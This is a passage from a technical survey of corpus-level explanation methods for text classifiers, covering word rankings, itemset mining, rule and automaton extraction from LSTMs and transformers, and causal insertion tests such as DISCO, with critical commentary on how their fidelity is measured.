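Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, dealt with frequency more simply. They used attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words into one representation of the text. For each predicted class, they added up a word's attention weights and divided the total by the sum of a constant and the word's frequency in the training corpus. Dividing by frequency lowers the scores of common words, while the constant keeps rare words from scoring too high.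 With a constant of 1,000, and with anchor counts in place of attention, "the", "broke" and "tipping" would get 0.005, 0.029 and 0.001, so "broke" would again rank first.

Two of the lists revealed quirks in the data. "Boston" and "Massachusetts" ranked high for business news because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. For positive film reviews, the digits 7, 8 and 9 ranked near the top because reviewers often wrote their rating in the text.

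To check the lists, Shi and colleagues built a simple classifier from the word scores, using only the five words with the highest attention in each text. It agreed with the original model on 84% to 86% of test texts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task would agree on 82% of texts even if their errors were unrelated. The disagreements were still useful for finding errors. On film reviews, one of the original models was wrong on 17% of the texts where the simple classifier disagreed with it and 6% of those where they agreed.

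### Removing the top words

A good ranking should put words first whose removal changes the model's output most. Mor and colleagues measured this with the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They took the top k words for a class, removed them one after another from every text that the model had assigned to the class, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell:

AOPC = 1/(k + 1) × average over texts d of Σ from i = 1 to k of [ P(d) − P(dᵢ) ]

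Here P is the model's probability for the class and dᵢ is the text without the top i words. Suppose the list is "great" then "fun", and a review's probability of being positive falls from 0.95 to 0.60 without "great" and to 0.45 without either word. The drops are 0.35 and 0.50, so the review contributes 0.85/3, or about 0.28. A review that contains neither word contributes zero.

The researchers ran the test with the top 20 words on four datasets, using only texts of up to 200 characters because longer ones gave fewer anchors.

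| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus tweets | positive, neutral, negative | 16,000 | 12,500 |
| Tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma* | positive, neutral, negative | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| Amazon toy reviews | spam, not spam | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Amazon home and kitchen reviews | spam, not spam | 12,000 | 9,000 |

With the neural network DeBERTa as the classifier, the probabilistic score had the steepest initial rise in every case. The root and the entropy-weighted score did about as well, and the average did worst. Results were similar for BERT, an older network, and for logistic regression.

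The near-tie isn't surprising, because AOPC favors frequent words. Removing "tipping" might flip the prediction for the one review that contains it, but this hardly affects an average over thousands of reviews. A useless "the" only takes up a place in the list. The test therefore exposes the average's weakness much more clearly than the root's. Mor and colleagues prefer their score because its lists are more informative to read, which they say AOPC doesn't capture.

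Their probabilistic score beat a baseline that ignores anchors and ranks each word by its confidence for the class. But confidence, like the average, favors rare words, so the result doesn't show that anchors would beat a better co-occurrence score such as NPMI.

### From two days to minutes

Finding anchors is slow because the method makes many altered copies of a text for each of its words, and the model has to classify every copy. The public version of Anchors took almost two days on 10,000 texts, and more efficient code reduced this to a little over an hour. Mor and colleagues then made the computation up to 30 times faster, usually with little loss of quality.

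Their program keeps a running list of the best 20 words and updates it after each text, so a user can stop early. Before it tests a word, it calculates the score the word would reach if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. If that score is too low for the top 20, the program skips the word, which saves 30% to 40% of the running time. It also draws replacements from the 50 most likely words instead of 500, which often improved the rankings. It accepts less certainty about each anchor, because individual errors matter less in a total over many texts. The faster versions generally shared about 80% of their top words with the full computation.

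The program also skips rare words and stop words, which are very common words that researchers often remove using a standard list. This saves time but can hide important results. For example, "not" was the top word for genuine toy reviews until the researchers removed stop words.

### Adding a top word to other texts

Mor and colleagues also tested some of the top words. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ten word for one class, appended each sentence to all texts of the opposite class, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. Then they replaced the word with a control word that should have had little effect on the classification. The table gives six of their eight sentences.

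| Class the word indicates | Appended sentence (top word / control) | Drop with top word (%) | Drop with control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine toy review | I was a bit disappointed / unsatisfied with this game's performance. | 32 | 2 |
| Genuine toy review | It is just a small / usual item. | 60 | 8 |
| Spam toy review | This store contained classic / board games. | 52 | 0 |
| Spam toy review | That game's theme is love / animals. | 44 | 6 |
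| Positive tweet | People should support / back others more. | 62 | 1 |
| Negative tweet | People shouldn't fret over this crisis / situation. | 62 | 2 |

Both numbers are drops in accuracy. The original paper's caption describes them as accuracy before and after the change, but this contradicts the column heading and the description of the experiment. Across all eight sentences, accuracy dropped by an average of 52% with the top words and 3.5% with the controls.

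This is strong evidence that the words themselves influence the model. "Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same thing, so a model that responded to the complaint should have reacted to both. But the researchers chose the words and wrote the sentences by hand, so the test confirms a few entries near the top of the lists and doesn't show how many of the 20 words would pass. The method also handles only single words. Mor and colleagues left combinations to future work because there are so many more of them.

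### Crediting groups of words

Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, presented a system called T-EBAnO that scores groups of words. It takes the numerical representations that a network's inner layers compute for the words of a text and puts similar ones into the same group, on the theory that the model treats them as related. It then deletes one group at a time. If the predicted class had probability p before the deletion and has probability r afterward, the group's influence is

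x / (1 + |x|), where x = r(1 − r/p) − p(1 − p/r)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.50 gives 0.55, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.99.

For the global ranking, T-EBAnO takes only the most influential group of words from each text, reduces the words to their dictionary forms, and adds the group's full influence to each word's total. Ventura and colleagues call this total the global absolute influence (GAI). In one negative review, the group was "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", with an influence of 0.98, so "movie" got as much credit as "awful".

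The global relative influence (GRI) corrects for words that matter to several classes:

GRI(c, w) = max( 0, GAI(c, w) − Σ over other classes c′ of GAI(c′, w) )

If "movie" has a total of 50 for positive reviews and 40 for negative ones, its relative influence is 10 for positive and 0 for negative. These totals also depend on how many texts the model assigns to each class, so the researchers later divided them by that number. Like the entropy factor, the subtraction removes words spread evenly over the classes, but a common, unimportant word can still remain if it happens to occur more in one class.

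In 400 film reviews classified by BERT, "movie", "film" and "story" had high absolute influence for both classes. After the subtraction, "book" stood out for negative reviews. Ventura and colleagues found in the data that reviewers often compared films unfavorably with the books they were based on. "Movie" and "film" stayed high for positive reviews, probably more because of the undivided credit than because of the model.

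They also analyzed a model that labeled 2,250 online comments as toxic or clean. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word. Insults such as "stupid" and "idiot" ranked high for toxic comments, but so did "black", "woman", "gay" and the names of certain politicians. The model gave a 17% probability of toxicity to a sentence calling one of these politicians an awesome man and 89% to one calling the same person an intellectual. The effect of the name evidently depends on the other words, which a single total can't show.

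The ranking for clean comments rests on much less evidence. T-EBAnO found a group of words with an influence of at least 0.5 in 99% of the toxic comments but in only 15% of the clean ones, probably because a comment counts as clean by default, so deleting words rarely changes the prediction.

### Phrases and separate rankings

Some researchers have extended word scores to phrases. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) calculates global and n-gram scores for a classifier of Amazon electronics reviews, and others have scored phrases inside an LSTM. Yuan and colleagues, in their work on detecting chatbots, average the scores of the words in a phrase. Averaging is quick, but it can't show whether combining the words changes their effect. In the earlier "not bad" example, where SHAP gave the words +1 and 0, the phrase would get 0.5,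 as would any phrase made of two unrelated words that scored 0.5 each.

Yuan and colleagues also compared one word list for the whole corpus with their separate lists for each kind of customer action. They built the lists in two ways, with a score adapted from Mor and colleagues and with log-odds, which compare how often a word pushes toward each class. The separate lists had a higher AOPC in every comparison, across two datasets and both classes. Part of the gain may come from a list for the right situation containing more words that occur in the message. AOPC was lower for messages classified as human, probably because people's wording varies more and fewer of the listed words appear in any one message.

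All these rankings need a fixed set of classes, which models that generate text don't have. *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025) observes that global explanations seem to be rare for these models because their inputs and outputs vary so much. Scores for single outputs are more common.

### Itemsets with high summed Shapley values

Napolitano and Cagliero (2023), in *GX-HUI*, combined attributions with itemset mining. They used high-utility itemset mining, which is useful to a shop that wants to know which combinations of products bring in the most money, and not just which ones sell most often. Each item in a purchase has a utility, such as its profit. In GX-HUI, the items are the feature values in one row of data, and the utility of an item is its Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. The utility of an itemset I is

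u(I) = Σ over rows containing I of Σ over items i in I of φᵢ

where φᵢ is the item's Shapley value in that row. GX-HUI returns the itemsets with the highest utility for each class.

Apriori's pruning rule doesn't work here, because a set can have a higher utility than any of its parts. Suppose "gripping" and "finale" occur in the same five reviews, and each word has a value of 1 in each review. Each word has a utility of 5, but the pair has a utility of 10. If the threshold is 8, Apriori would discard both words and never consider the pair.

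Miners therefore prune with an upper bound. The standard bound, transaction-weighted utility, adds up the values of all the items in every row that contains the itemset. Adding an item to the set can't increase the number of matching rows, so the bound never rises as the set grows, and no larger set can have a utility above it. If the words in each of the five reviews have a total value of 3, the bound for "gripping" is 15 and the search continues. A word that occurs in only two such reviews has a bound of 6, so the program can discard it and every combination that includes it. EFIM, the miner that Napolitano and Cagliero used, has tighter bounds that count only the items already in the set and those the search could still add.

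These bounds require non-negative values, because a negative value could make a row's total lower than the utility of some of its items. Napolitano and Cagliero's summary statistics leave out the sign of the Shapley values, so a feature that counts against a class can look as important as one that supports it.

A high utility also doesn't mean that the items work together, because utility only adds up their separate contributions. One of the test datasets, Monks, has a known rule: a row is positive if feature a5 is 1 or if a1 and a2 are equal. The value a5 = 1 was rightly prominent, and a5 appeared in 80% of the top 20 itemsets for the positive class. But the list also paired a5 = 1 with a3 = 2, although a3 plays no part in the rule. Any item with a positive contribution raises the utility of a set it often occurs with, so irrelevant items are hard to keep out.

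Napolitano and Cagliero tested GX-HUI on four tables with 6 to 13 features, not on text, and left a measure of explanation quality to future work. They recommend 20 itemsets for tables with a few hundred rows but 1,000 for tables with thousands, which is too many for most people to read. Mining text would probably be harder, because in a 200-word review the bound for a pair of words may include the values of the other 198. The bound would then usually be far above the pair's actual utility and would rule out few candidates.

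## Lists of patterns that imitate a model

A list of patterns becomes a classifier once each pattern has a class. The list's fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the model on the same texts. Unlike accuracy, fidelity measures agreement with the model's predictions rather than the gold labels, so a faithful list has to repeat the model's mistakes.

For the crude film classifier, one such list predicts positive if a review contains "great" or "fun" and negative otherwise. It matches the classifier on all ten reviews, so its fidelity is 100%, although it gets only seven right. The two would disagree on a review with both "fun" and "boring", which the classifier would score −1 but the list would label positive. None of the ten reviews mixes words like that.

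### One factor per word

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned LSTMs into lists of phrases. An LSTM updates a memory c after every word. At the end of the text it computes a score for each class from this memory and converts the scores into probabilities. Each word's contribution can be defined as the change in memory when the network reads it, so the exponential of the score for class i splits exactly into one factor per word:

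exp(scoreᵢ) = βᵢ₁ × βᵢ₂ × … × βᵢₜ, where βᵢⱼ = exp( Wᵢ · [ o ⊙ (tanh cⱼ − tanh cⱼ₋₁) ] )

Here Wᵢ holds the weights for class i, o is a filter that the network applies to its memory at the end, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. In the product, the intermediate memories cancel, leaving only the final one. A word with a factor of 1 has no effect, and one with a factor of 2 doubles the class's weight before the network converts the weights into probabilities.

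These factors don't account for forgetting. An LSTM can erase part of its memory later in the text, but a word would still get credit for a contribution that has vanished by the end. Murdoch and Szlam tried a second version that scales each contribution by how much of it remains at the last word. On an encyclopedia article about a film, with a question about its cast, this version gave nearly every word a factor of 1 and picked out "it stars" and the actor's name, while the first version gave high and low factors to words throughout the article.

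A phrase's score compares its average contribution to the two classes:

S₁(phrase) = average product of its words' factors for class 1 / average product of its words' factors for class 2

Suppose "hidden gem" occurs in two restaurant reviews, with products of 2.4 and 1.6 for the positive class and 0.5 and 0.3 for the negative class. The averages are 2 and 0.4, so the phrase scores 5 for positive and 1/5 for negative. The program files it under positive with a score of 5.

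There are too many phrases to score them all, so Murdoch and Szlam considered only runs of up to five words with factors above 1.1. They sorted these phrases by score. To classify a new text, a program goes down the list and returns the class of the first phrase it finds in the text.

They also adapted the method to WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. An LSTM answers them by reading encyclopedia articles and deciding whether each name in an article is the answer. The patterns end in a placeholder for any name, as in "written by [name]" or "film adapted from [name]", and the program returns the name that the highest-ranked pattern matches.

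| Accuracy (%) | LSTM | Rules, factors adjusted for forgetting | Rules, unadjusted factors | Rules, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

Both versions of the factors did much better than Murdoch and Szlam's gradient baseline. The adjustment for forgetting helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, but not on the single sentences of the Stanford data. This makes sense, because an LSTM has less time to forget in a short text.

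### Accuracy doesn't measure imitation

All these numbers measure agreement with the gold labels, so they limit fidelity but don't determine it. If a network is right on 95.3% of Yelp reviews and a list on 86.5%, they must disagree on at least 8.8% of reviews, and on at most 18.2% if they never make the same mistake. The list's fidelity is therefore between 81.8% and 91.2%. For the better list on the Stanford data, the range is 64.7% to 90.1%, which is too wide to be of much use.

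Murdoch and Szlam write that their rules approximate the WikiMovies network with less than 6% error, but 5.8 points is the gap in accuracy between the two. The rules and the network therefore disagree in at least 5.8% of cases, and could disagree in up to about 46%. Murdoch and Szlam also list an earlier result of 82.6% accuracy on the Stanford data for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words. Naive Bayes is more accurate than both lists, although it has no connection to the LSTM, and it could even agree with the LSTM more often than they do.

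The phrases look sensible. For Yelp, they include "worst customer service ever" and "never go back there", and for negative film reviews "banal dialogue" and "fart jokes". But some phrases cause errors. "Witty dialogue" ranks as a positive phrase, so the list misclassified a review that called a film boring because it treated the witty dialogue of a classic too casually. "Gets the job done" and "is a great" caused similar errors, and "mess" led to a negative classification for a review that called a film a gorgeous, breathtaking mess. The LSTM classified all of these reviews correctly.

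This happens partly because the program stops at the first match in the list. It doesn't check whether another phrase in the same review suggests the opposite label, whereas the LSTM multiplies the contributions of all the words.

### If-then rules from gradients

Rules with several conditions can represent some of these interactions. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) learned such rules for a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. They fitted the rules to the network's predictions rather than the gold labels, so the rules' score measures fidelity to the network.

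For each post, they computed the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to each word and multiplied it by the word's value in the input. They kept only the sign of the result, which was 1 if the word raised the probability of the predicted class, −1 if it lowered it, and 0 if the word was absent. They then selected 1,000 words and passed their signs to RIPPER, a rule learner. RIPPER adds conditions to a rule as long as they help it single out a class, then removes conditions that don't help on texts it has set aside. It removes the texts that the finished rule covers and learns another rule from the rest.

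The rules reached a fidelity of 0.80, measured as a macro-averaged F-score. The F-score combines precision with recall (the share of the posts the network assigns to a class that the rules also assign to it). Macro-averaging gives every class the same weight, which matters when the classes differ in size. For example, if a network labels 90% of patients healthy, a rule that labels everyone healthy matches it on 90% of patients but has a macro F-score of 0.47.

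Here precision was 0.95 and recall 0.69, so the rules were usually right when they applied but missed nearly a third of the posts. Space was easiest, with an F-score of 0.90, because single words such as "orbit" and "NASA" were enough. The rules for electronics often worked by elimination. One required "used" and the absence of eight other words, including "medication" and "key", which would suggest medicine and cryptography. Other rules are hard to interpret. One for space, which covered three posts, required "idea" to count in favor of the class and "probably" to count against it.

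The 0.80 is probably too high for new posts. Sushil and colleagues fitted the rules to the network's predictions on the test posts and scored them on the same predictions. They also ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings and kept the best result for each class. The F-scores had standard deviations of 10 to 18 points between runs.

### Skip-gram decision lists

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) corrected this in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*. Their new method, UNRAVEL, learns rules from a network's predictions on the training texts, uses a second set of texts to choose the settings, and measures fidelity on a third. It also works on LSTMs, which represent each word by a vector of numbers and so have a separate gradient for each number. To get one score per word, UNRAVEL multiplies each gradient by the corresponding number and adds up the products.

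A skip-gram's importance is the average score of its words. UNRAVEL starts with skip-grams of one to four words with at most two skipped tokens. It keeps the 50 most important in each text, then narrows these to the 5,000 with the highest total importance over the training set, ignoring signs. It sorts their scores into five levels: strongly negative, weakly negative, absent, weakly positive and strongly positive. A rule learner called PART then builds small decision trees and turns paths through them into an ordered list of rules.

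To test whether the rules were right, the researchers generated 70,000 artificial medical documents and labeled them with a known rule based on guidelines for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For 50,000 of them, they combined real sentences from hospital notes: one about an infection, six about signs of inflammation such as a fast heartbeat, and ten unrelated ones. The other 20,000 documents contained only unrelated sentences. A document counted as septic if it affirmed the infection and at least two of the signs. A separate program decided which mentions were negated, and its mistakes added some noise.

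The first rule for the most accurate network was close to the labeling rule. It required "infection" and two signs of inflammation to be strongly positive, and phrases such as "no infection" to be absent. It covered 17,466 training documents, all of which the network had labeled septic.

The table compares UNRAVEL with a baseline that gave the rule learner only the presence or absence of the most frequent skip-grams. Fidelity is the macro F-score in percent.

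| Data | Baseline fidelity | Baseline rules | UNRAVEL fidelity | UNRAVEL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sepsis documents (four networks) | 76–84 | 26–63 | 98–100 | 2–49 |
| Hospital notes including discharge notes | 61.7 | 825 | 97.9 | 16 |
| Hospital notes without discharge notes | did not finish | – | 77.3 | 196 |
| Stanford film reviews | did not finish | – | 80.2 | 87 |

The rules for the discharge notes showed that the network mostly relied on the word "sepsis" itself, which appeared in about 70% of septic patients' notes and 13% of other patients' notes. This is useful for developers to know, because a model that only finds diagnoses doctors have already written down won't help them make new ones.

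On the film reviews, UNRAVEL had higher fidelity than a global version of Anchors (80.2 against 70.3), but it used 87 rules and Anchors used ten. The Anchors rules were single words, and several were useless to a reader, such as "the" for negative and "a" for positive.

UNRAVEL's very high scores should be read with some caution, because its conditions aren't plain text patterns. A condition such as "infection is strongly positive" refers to the gradient for the class that the network predicted. In one document that the network labeled non-septic, "hyperglycemia" got a negative score, but the rule for septic documents requires a strongly positive one. The sign of a word's score can therefore reveal the prediction that the rule is supposed to reproduce.

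The same thing would happen with the film classifier. A review with "great", "bad" and "boring" scores −2, so the prediction is negative, and "great" counts against it. The rule "if 'great' is positive, predict positive" correctly doesn't apply, but using that rule requires running the model. The plain rule "if the review contains 'great', predict positive" gets this review wrong.

It isn't clear how much of the gain over the baseline comes from this, because UNRAVEL also selected more relevant skip-grams. A fairer baseline would have used the same 5,000 skip-grams but only recorded whether each was present.

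### Confident itemsets

*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* again uses conditions that anyone can check by reading the text. The program groups texts by the class the model predicts and looks for sets of words that have a high confidence for one class, even if the sets are rare. To classify a text, it adds up the confidences of all matching sets for each class and picks the class with the highest total. For the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the sets {where}, {stadium} and {where, stadium} add 0.89, 0.67 and 1.0 to the class for locations, while {mile} adds 0.67 to the class for counts. The program therefore picks "location", as the LSTM did.

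The table shows how often this method and two others gave the same answer as an LSTM when they explained single predictions. MUSE learns if-then rules from frequent itemsets.

| Fidelity (%) | Confident itemsets | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 92.5 | 85.9 | 75.4 |
| Film review phrases | 89.1 | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Text message spam | 91.0 | 83.2 | 73.1 |

LIME's word weights imitated the model better than MUSE's rules on all three text datasets, although MUSE did better on two of three tabular datasets. Frequent words in a text are rarely the informative ones, so a rule learner that starts from them has few useful words from which to build rules. Twenty researchers and students also rated MUSE's explanations of text predictions lowest for interpretability, at 1.2 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for LIME and 3.3 for confident itemsets.

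The comparison favors confident itemsets, though, because the program took its counts from the same test-set predictions it was explaining. A word that occurs in only one text always has a confidence of 100% for whichever class the model chose, so the list can match some predictions simply by recording them. The method also requires every subset of a confident itemset to be confident. This keeps the search fast but excludes pairs of words that are informative only together.

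A list also has to be short enough to read. In a global explanation of the question classifier, 40 confident itemsets matched 76% of its predictions. To match the same share, LIME needed 70 words and MUSE needed 80 itemsets.

### The same answers for different reasons

Even a list with perfect fidelity may have little to do with how the model works. For the ten film reviews, another list predicts positive if the review contains "fun", "cast" or "film", and negative otherwise. Its fidelity is 100%, the same as that of the list with "great" and "fun". But "cast" and "film" have no effect on the classifier's score, and the list leaves out "great", "bad" and "boring", so it would call "bad film" positive.

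With more reviews, the two lists would eventually give different answers. But some words nearly always occur together, and even a large corpus doesn't show which of them the model uses. Sushil and colleagues note that RIPPER may return only one of several such words.

They also checked how similar their best sets of rules were to one another. In sets whose F-scores were within 1% of the best, an average of 50% to 79% of the rules exactly matched rules in the chosen set, depending on the class. Yet these sets gave 94% to 97% of the posts the same label as the chosen set. The rule comparison is strict, since two rules that differ in a single condition count as different. Still, a reader who saw only one set would have little reason to think that the others existed.

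In the UNRAVEL study, Sushil and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a rule learner given only a model's inputs and outputs may reach the same answers in a different way. They reply that scores from inside the model constrain the rules. This works in the film example, where "cast" and "film" have gradients of zero, so UNRAVEL would never pass them to the rule learner.

For a real network, the reply is only partly convincing. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing a word. In the artificial sepsis data, the researchers could compare each document's highest-scoring words with the terms that determined its label. For the three smaller networks, the overlap was between 35% and 50%. The largest network was about five points more accurate than the one with the highest overlap, but its overlap was about half as large.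 The researchers suggest that it used other words and that the reference terms were imperfect, since a network might need only "no" and "infection" from "no signs of infection". This seems plausible, but if so, knowing how the labels were determined isn't enough to tell whether an explanation of the network is right.

### Regular expressions and automata

A list of rules also doesn't describe the steps a network takes to process a sentence, but a finite automaton can. It reads a text word by word and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Any regular expression can be rewritten as an automaton and vice versa. For example, the skip-gram "not … great", with a gap of any length, can be written as an automaton with three states.

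| Current state | Next state after "not" | Next state after "great" | Next state after any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | seen "not" | start | start |
| seen "not" | seen "not" | match | seen "not" |
| match | match | match | match |

Each column can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, and the current state as a vector. Reading a word then means multiplying the vector by that word's matrix. A recurrent network also computes each new state from the previous state and the current word, though with a different formula. In *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this similarity to convert regular expressions into a network called an FA-RNN. They train the network on labeled texts and then convert it back into expressions. An ordinary expression either matches a text or doesn't, so converting back requires turning the trained weights into yes-or-no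 transitions, which can lose some of what the network learned.

FA-RNNs are readable because of how they are built, so they don't help someone who already has an ordinary LSTM. Programs can also learn regular expressions directly from labeled texts, with no network to imitate, so the expressions only need to be accurate.

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) record an existing LSTM's class probabilities after every word and group similar ones into states, 40 for a classifier of news titles and 20 for a classifier of toxic comments. Then they count how often each word moves the network from one state to another and convert the counts into probabilities.

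Most words are rare. The news data has 20,317 distinct words, and about half occur no more than about twice, so nothing is known about their effect in most of the 40 states. Wei and colleagues fill these gaps using the word's effects in similar states. Suppose a word has moved the network from state 1 to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2 to each of the two states once, but has never occurred in state 3. If state 1 gets twice the weight of state 2 because it is more similar to state 3, the weighted counts are 3 and 7, which gives probabilities of 30% and 70%. Wei and colleagues also assume that the network sometimes stays in its current state, since many words carry little information. If it does so half the time, the final probabilities of moving from state 3 to states 1 and 2 are 15% and 35%, and the probability of staying in state 3 is 50%.

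When the program filled the gaps with zeros, the automaton agreed with the LSTM on only 26% of news titles. Filling them with equal probabilities raised agreement to 60%, and borrowing from similar states raised it to 80%. With additional training texts and an adjustment that preserves more of the earlier context, agreement reached 84% on news titles and 94% on toxic comments.

But a person could hardly read these automata as explanations. The one for news titles has 40 states and 20,317 words, which means about 32 million transition probabilities. It may be easier for a program to analyze than the LSTM, but a developer would still have to extract a few important patterns from it.

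### Rules for attention in transformers

Most of today's language models are transformers, which use attention heads instead of passing a single memory from word to word. For each token, a head assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then mixes information from them in those proportions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

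The rules predict when a feature inside the model becomes active. Features are directions in the model's internal numbers that often correspond to something recognizable, and a separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds them. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" appears earlier in the text, so its rule is the skip-gram "If … then".

The method computes two scores from the model's weights. The attention score measures how strongly the current token attends to an earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier token promotes the feature. If both are high, the result is a skip-gram rule. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the result is an absence rule, because the earlier token takes attention away from tokens that would have activated the feature.

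One feature detects web addresses except those with "twitter" in them. It is active at "com" after "://", but "twitter" gets a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), and its value score is slightly negative. People usually interpret features by looking at texts that activate them, so they would easily miss this exception. The researchers also found counting rules, including a feature that tended to be more active the more often "games" occurred.

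With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each rule. The program shortlists the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by a gradient. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and were harder to predict.

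The researchers acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. The rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most from random texts that didn't activate it at all. Random texts rarely contain anything similar to the pattern, so the test would seldom expose a rule that is too broad. The evidence for absence rules is stronger. In the first layer, the researchers added up to four copies of a distracting word such as "twitter" to the beginning of texts that activated a feature. On average, the activation fell further with each copy. Absence rules also seem to be common, affecting more than a quarter of features even in the first layer.

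These rules are closer to the model's computation than UNRAVEL's, but they explain much less of the model's behavior. The inputs correspond directly to words only in the first layer. The method also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, and a rule for one internal feature isn't enough to predict what the model will write.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) makes descriptions of features more uniform by writing them in a small formal language. A description can require an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colors, and it can limit a match to a context such as politics. For a feature that is active on afternoon times, the description is a time followed by the exact string "p.m.". GPT-4o-mini writes each description from texts that activate the feature.

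In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary sentences and much shorter than those from one of the two standard methods (a median of 41 characters against 139). They were also more consistent, although the program produced identical descriptions of the same feature from different samples of texts only 34% of the time. The two methods that write ordinary sentences did so 12% and 0% of the time. Consistency makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing. A simple text search can't check most of the descriptions, because checking them requires judgments such as whether "green" occurs in a political context. In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini also made those judgments.

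For small transformers, one method comes closer to recovering the whole computation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of transformers. The program starts out as a faithful copy of the model, so it computes its answers the same way. The method then intervenes on parts of the program to find a small portion that is sufficient by itself. It often recovered short, readable programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. These models had learned algorithms and formal languages, tasks that a short program can solve, but it isn't clear that a short program can judge film reviews.

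## Tests that keep a pattern and change the text around it

A list of patterns can match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons, and checking the list on more texts of the same kind may never reveal this. A more direct check is to have a program insert a pattern into new texts, even ones nobody would write, and record what the model predicts.

For example, the ten film reviews couldn't distinguish the crude classifier from a version that adds 2 for "cast", but the new review "Fun cast but a boring plot" can. The crude classifier scores it −1 and predicts negative, while the other version scores it +1 and predicts positive.

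### Observing a pattern and inserting it

In a corpus, writers decide which words appear together. In an experiment, the researcher decides. The do-operator, a notation from the theory of causal inference, keeps the two situations apart:

P(ŷ | s) = Σ over c of P(ŷ | s, c) × P(c | s)

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ over c of P(ŷ | s, c) × P(c)

Here s is the pattern, c is the context (the rest of the text) and ŷ is the model's prediction. Both lines average the predictions over contexts. The first uses the contexts in which writers used the pattern, while the second uses contexts in general, whether or not the pattern fits.

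The classifier labels both reviews that contain "cast" as positive, so P(positive | cast) is 100%. Inserting "cast" into all ten reviews changes no score, so P(positive | do(cast)) is 60%, the same as the share of positive predictions before the insertion. The classifier labels the two reviews positive only because they also contain "great".

Zhang and colleagues based their method, DISCO, on this difference. They assume that a writer's intended meaning affects both the pattern and its context. For example, someone who dislikes a film may write "because he's" while complaining about a character and "dull" a line later. If the model reacts only to "dull", inserting "because he's" into unrelated texts won't change its predictions.

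### Following "because he's" through DISCO

"Because he's" is one of the rules that DISCO found in a BERT model trained on film reviews from the Movies dataset. DISCO first used DESQ to mine the training reviews for sequences of 4 to 10 tokens with a support of at least 20. "Because he's" has four tokens, since the apostrophe counts as one. DISCO then ran the model on the reviews and used NPMI to keep the sequences associated with one prediction, which for "because he's" was negative.

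The last step is the causality check. DISCO collects neutral contexts, which are texts from the training data on which the model is undecided:

|2 × P(positive | c) − 1| < ε

If ε were 0.1, the model's probability for positive would have to be between 45% and 55%. The program inserts the pattern into these contexts and averages the model's probability for the associated class. If the average exceeds 0.7, the pattern becomes a rule. One of the resulting texts begins "while because he's laughing at the movie" and goes on to describe two characters who swear and entertain children. The model consistently predicted negative for such texts, although "because he's" expresses no opinion of a film.

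Mor and colleagues had also added words to other texts, but they wrote their sentences by hand. DISCO can test hundreds of patterns automatically. The table shows how many patterns remained after each stage for BERT.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Frequent sequences | After the NPMI filter | After insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | whether a film review is positive | 350 | 228 | 154 |
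| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a document is true | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | whether a document is relevant to a claim about the climate | 272 | 79 | 77 |

In the last two datasets, each pattern is a pair of sequences, one from the question or claim and one from the document.

Insertion removed three quarters of the remaining candidates on SST-2 and a third on Movies, but almost none on the other two datasets. Either NPMI had already found the influential patterns there, or the test was too easy to pass. Inserting phrases with an NPMI near zero into the same contexts could distinguish these explanations. If those phrases passed just as often, passing would be weak evidence that a pattern is influential. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a control. The three MultiRC rules in their table of examples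 all predict "false", which a model might also predict whenever a question and document stop making sense, but three examples are too few to tell whether that happened.

### Garbled texts

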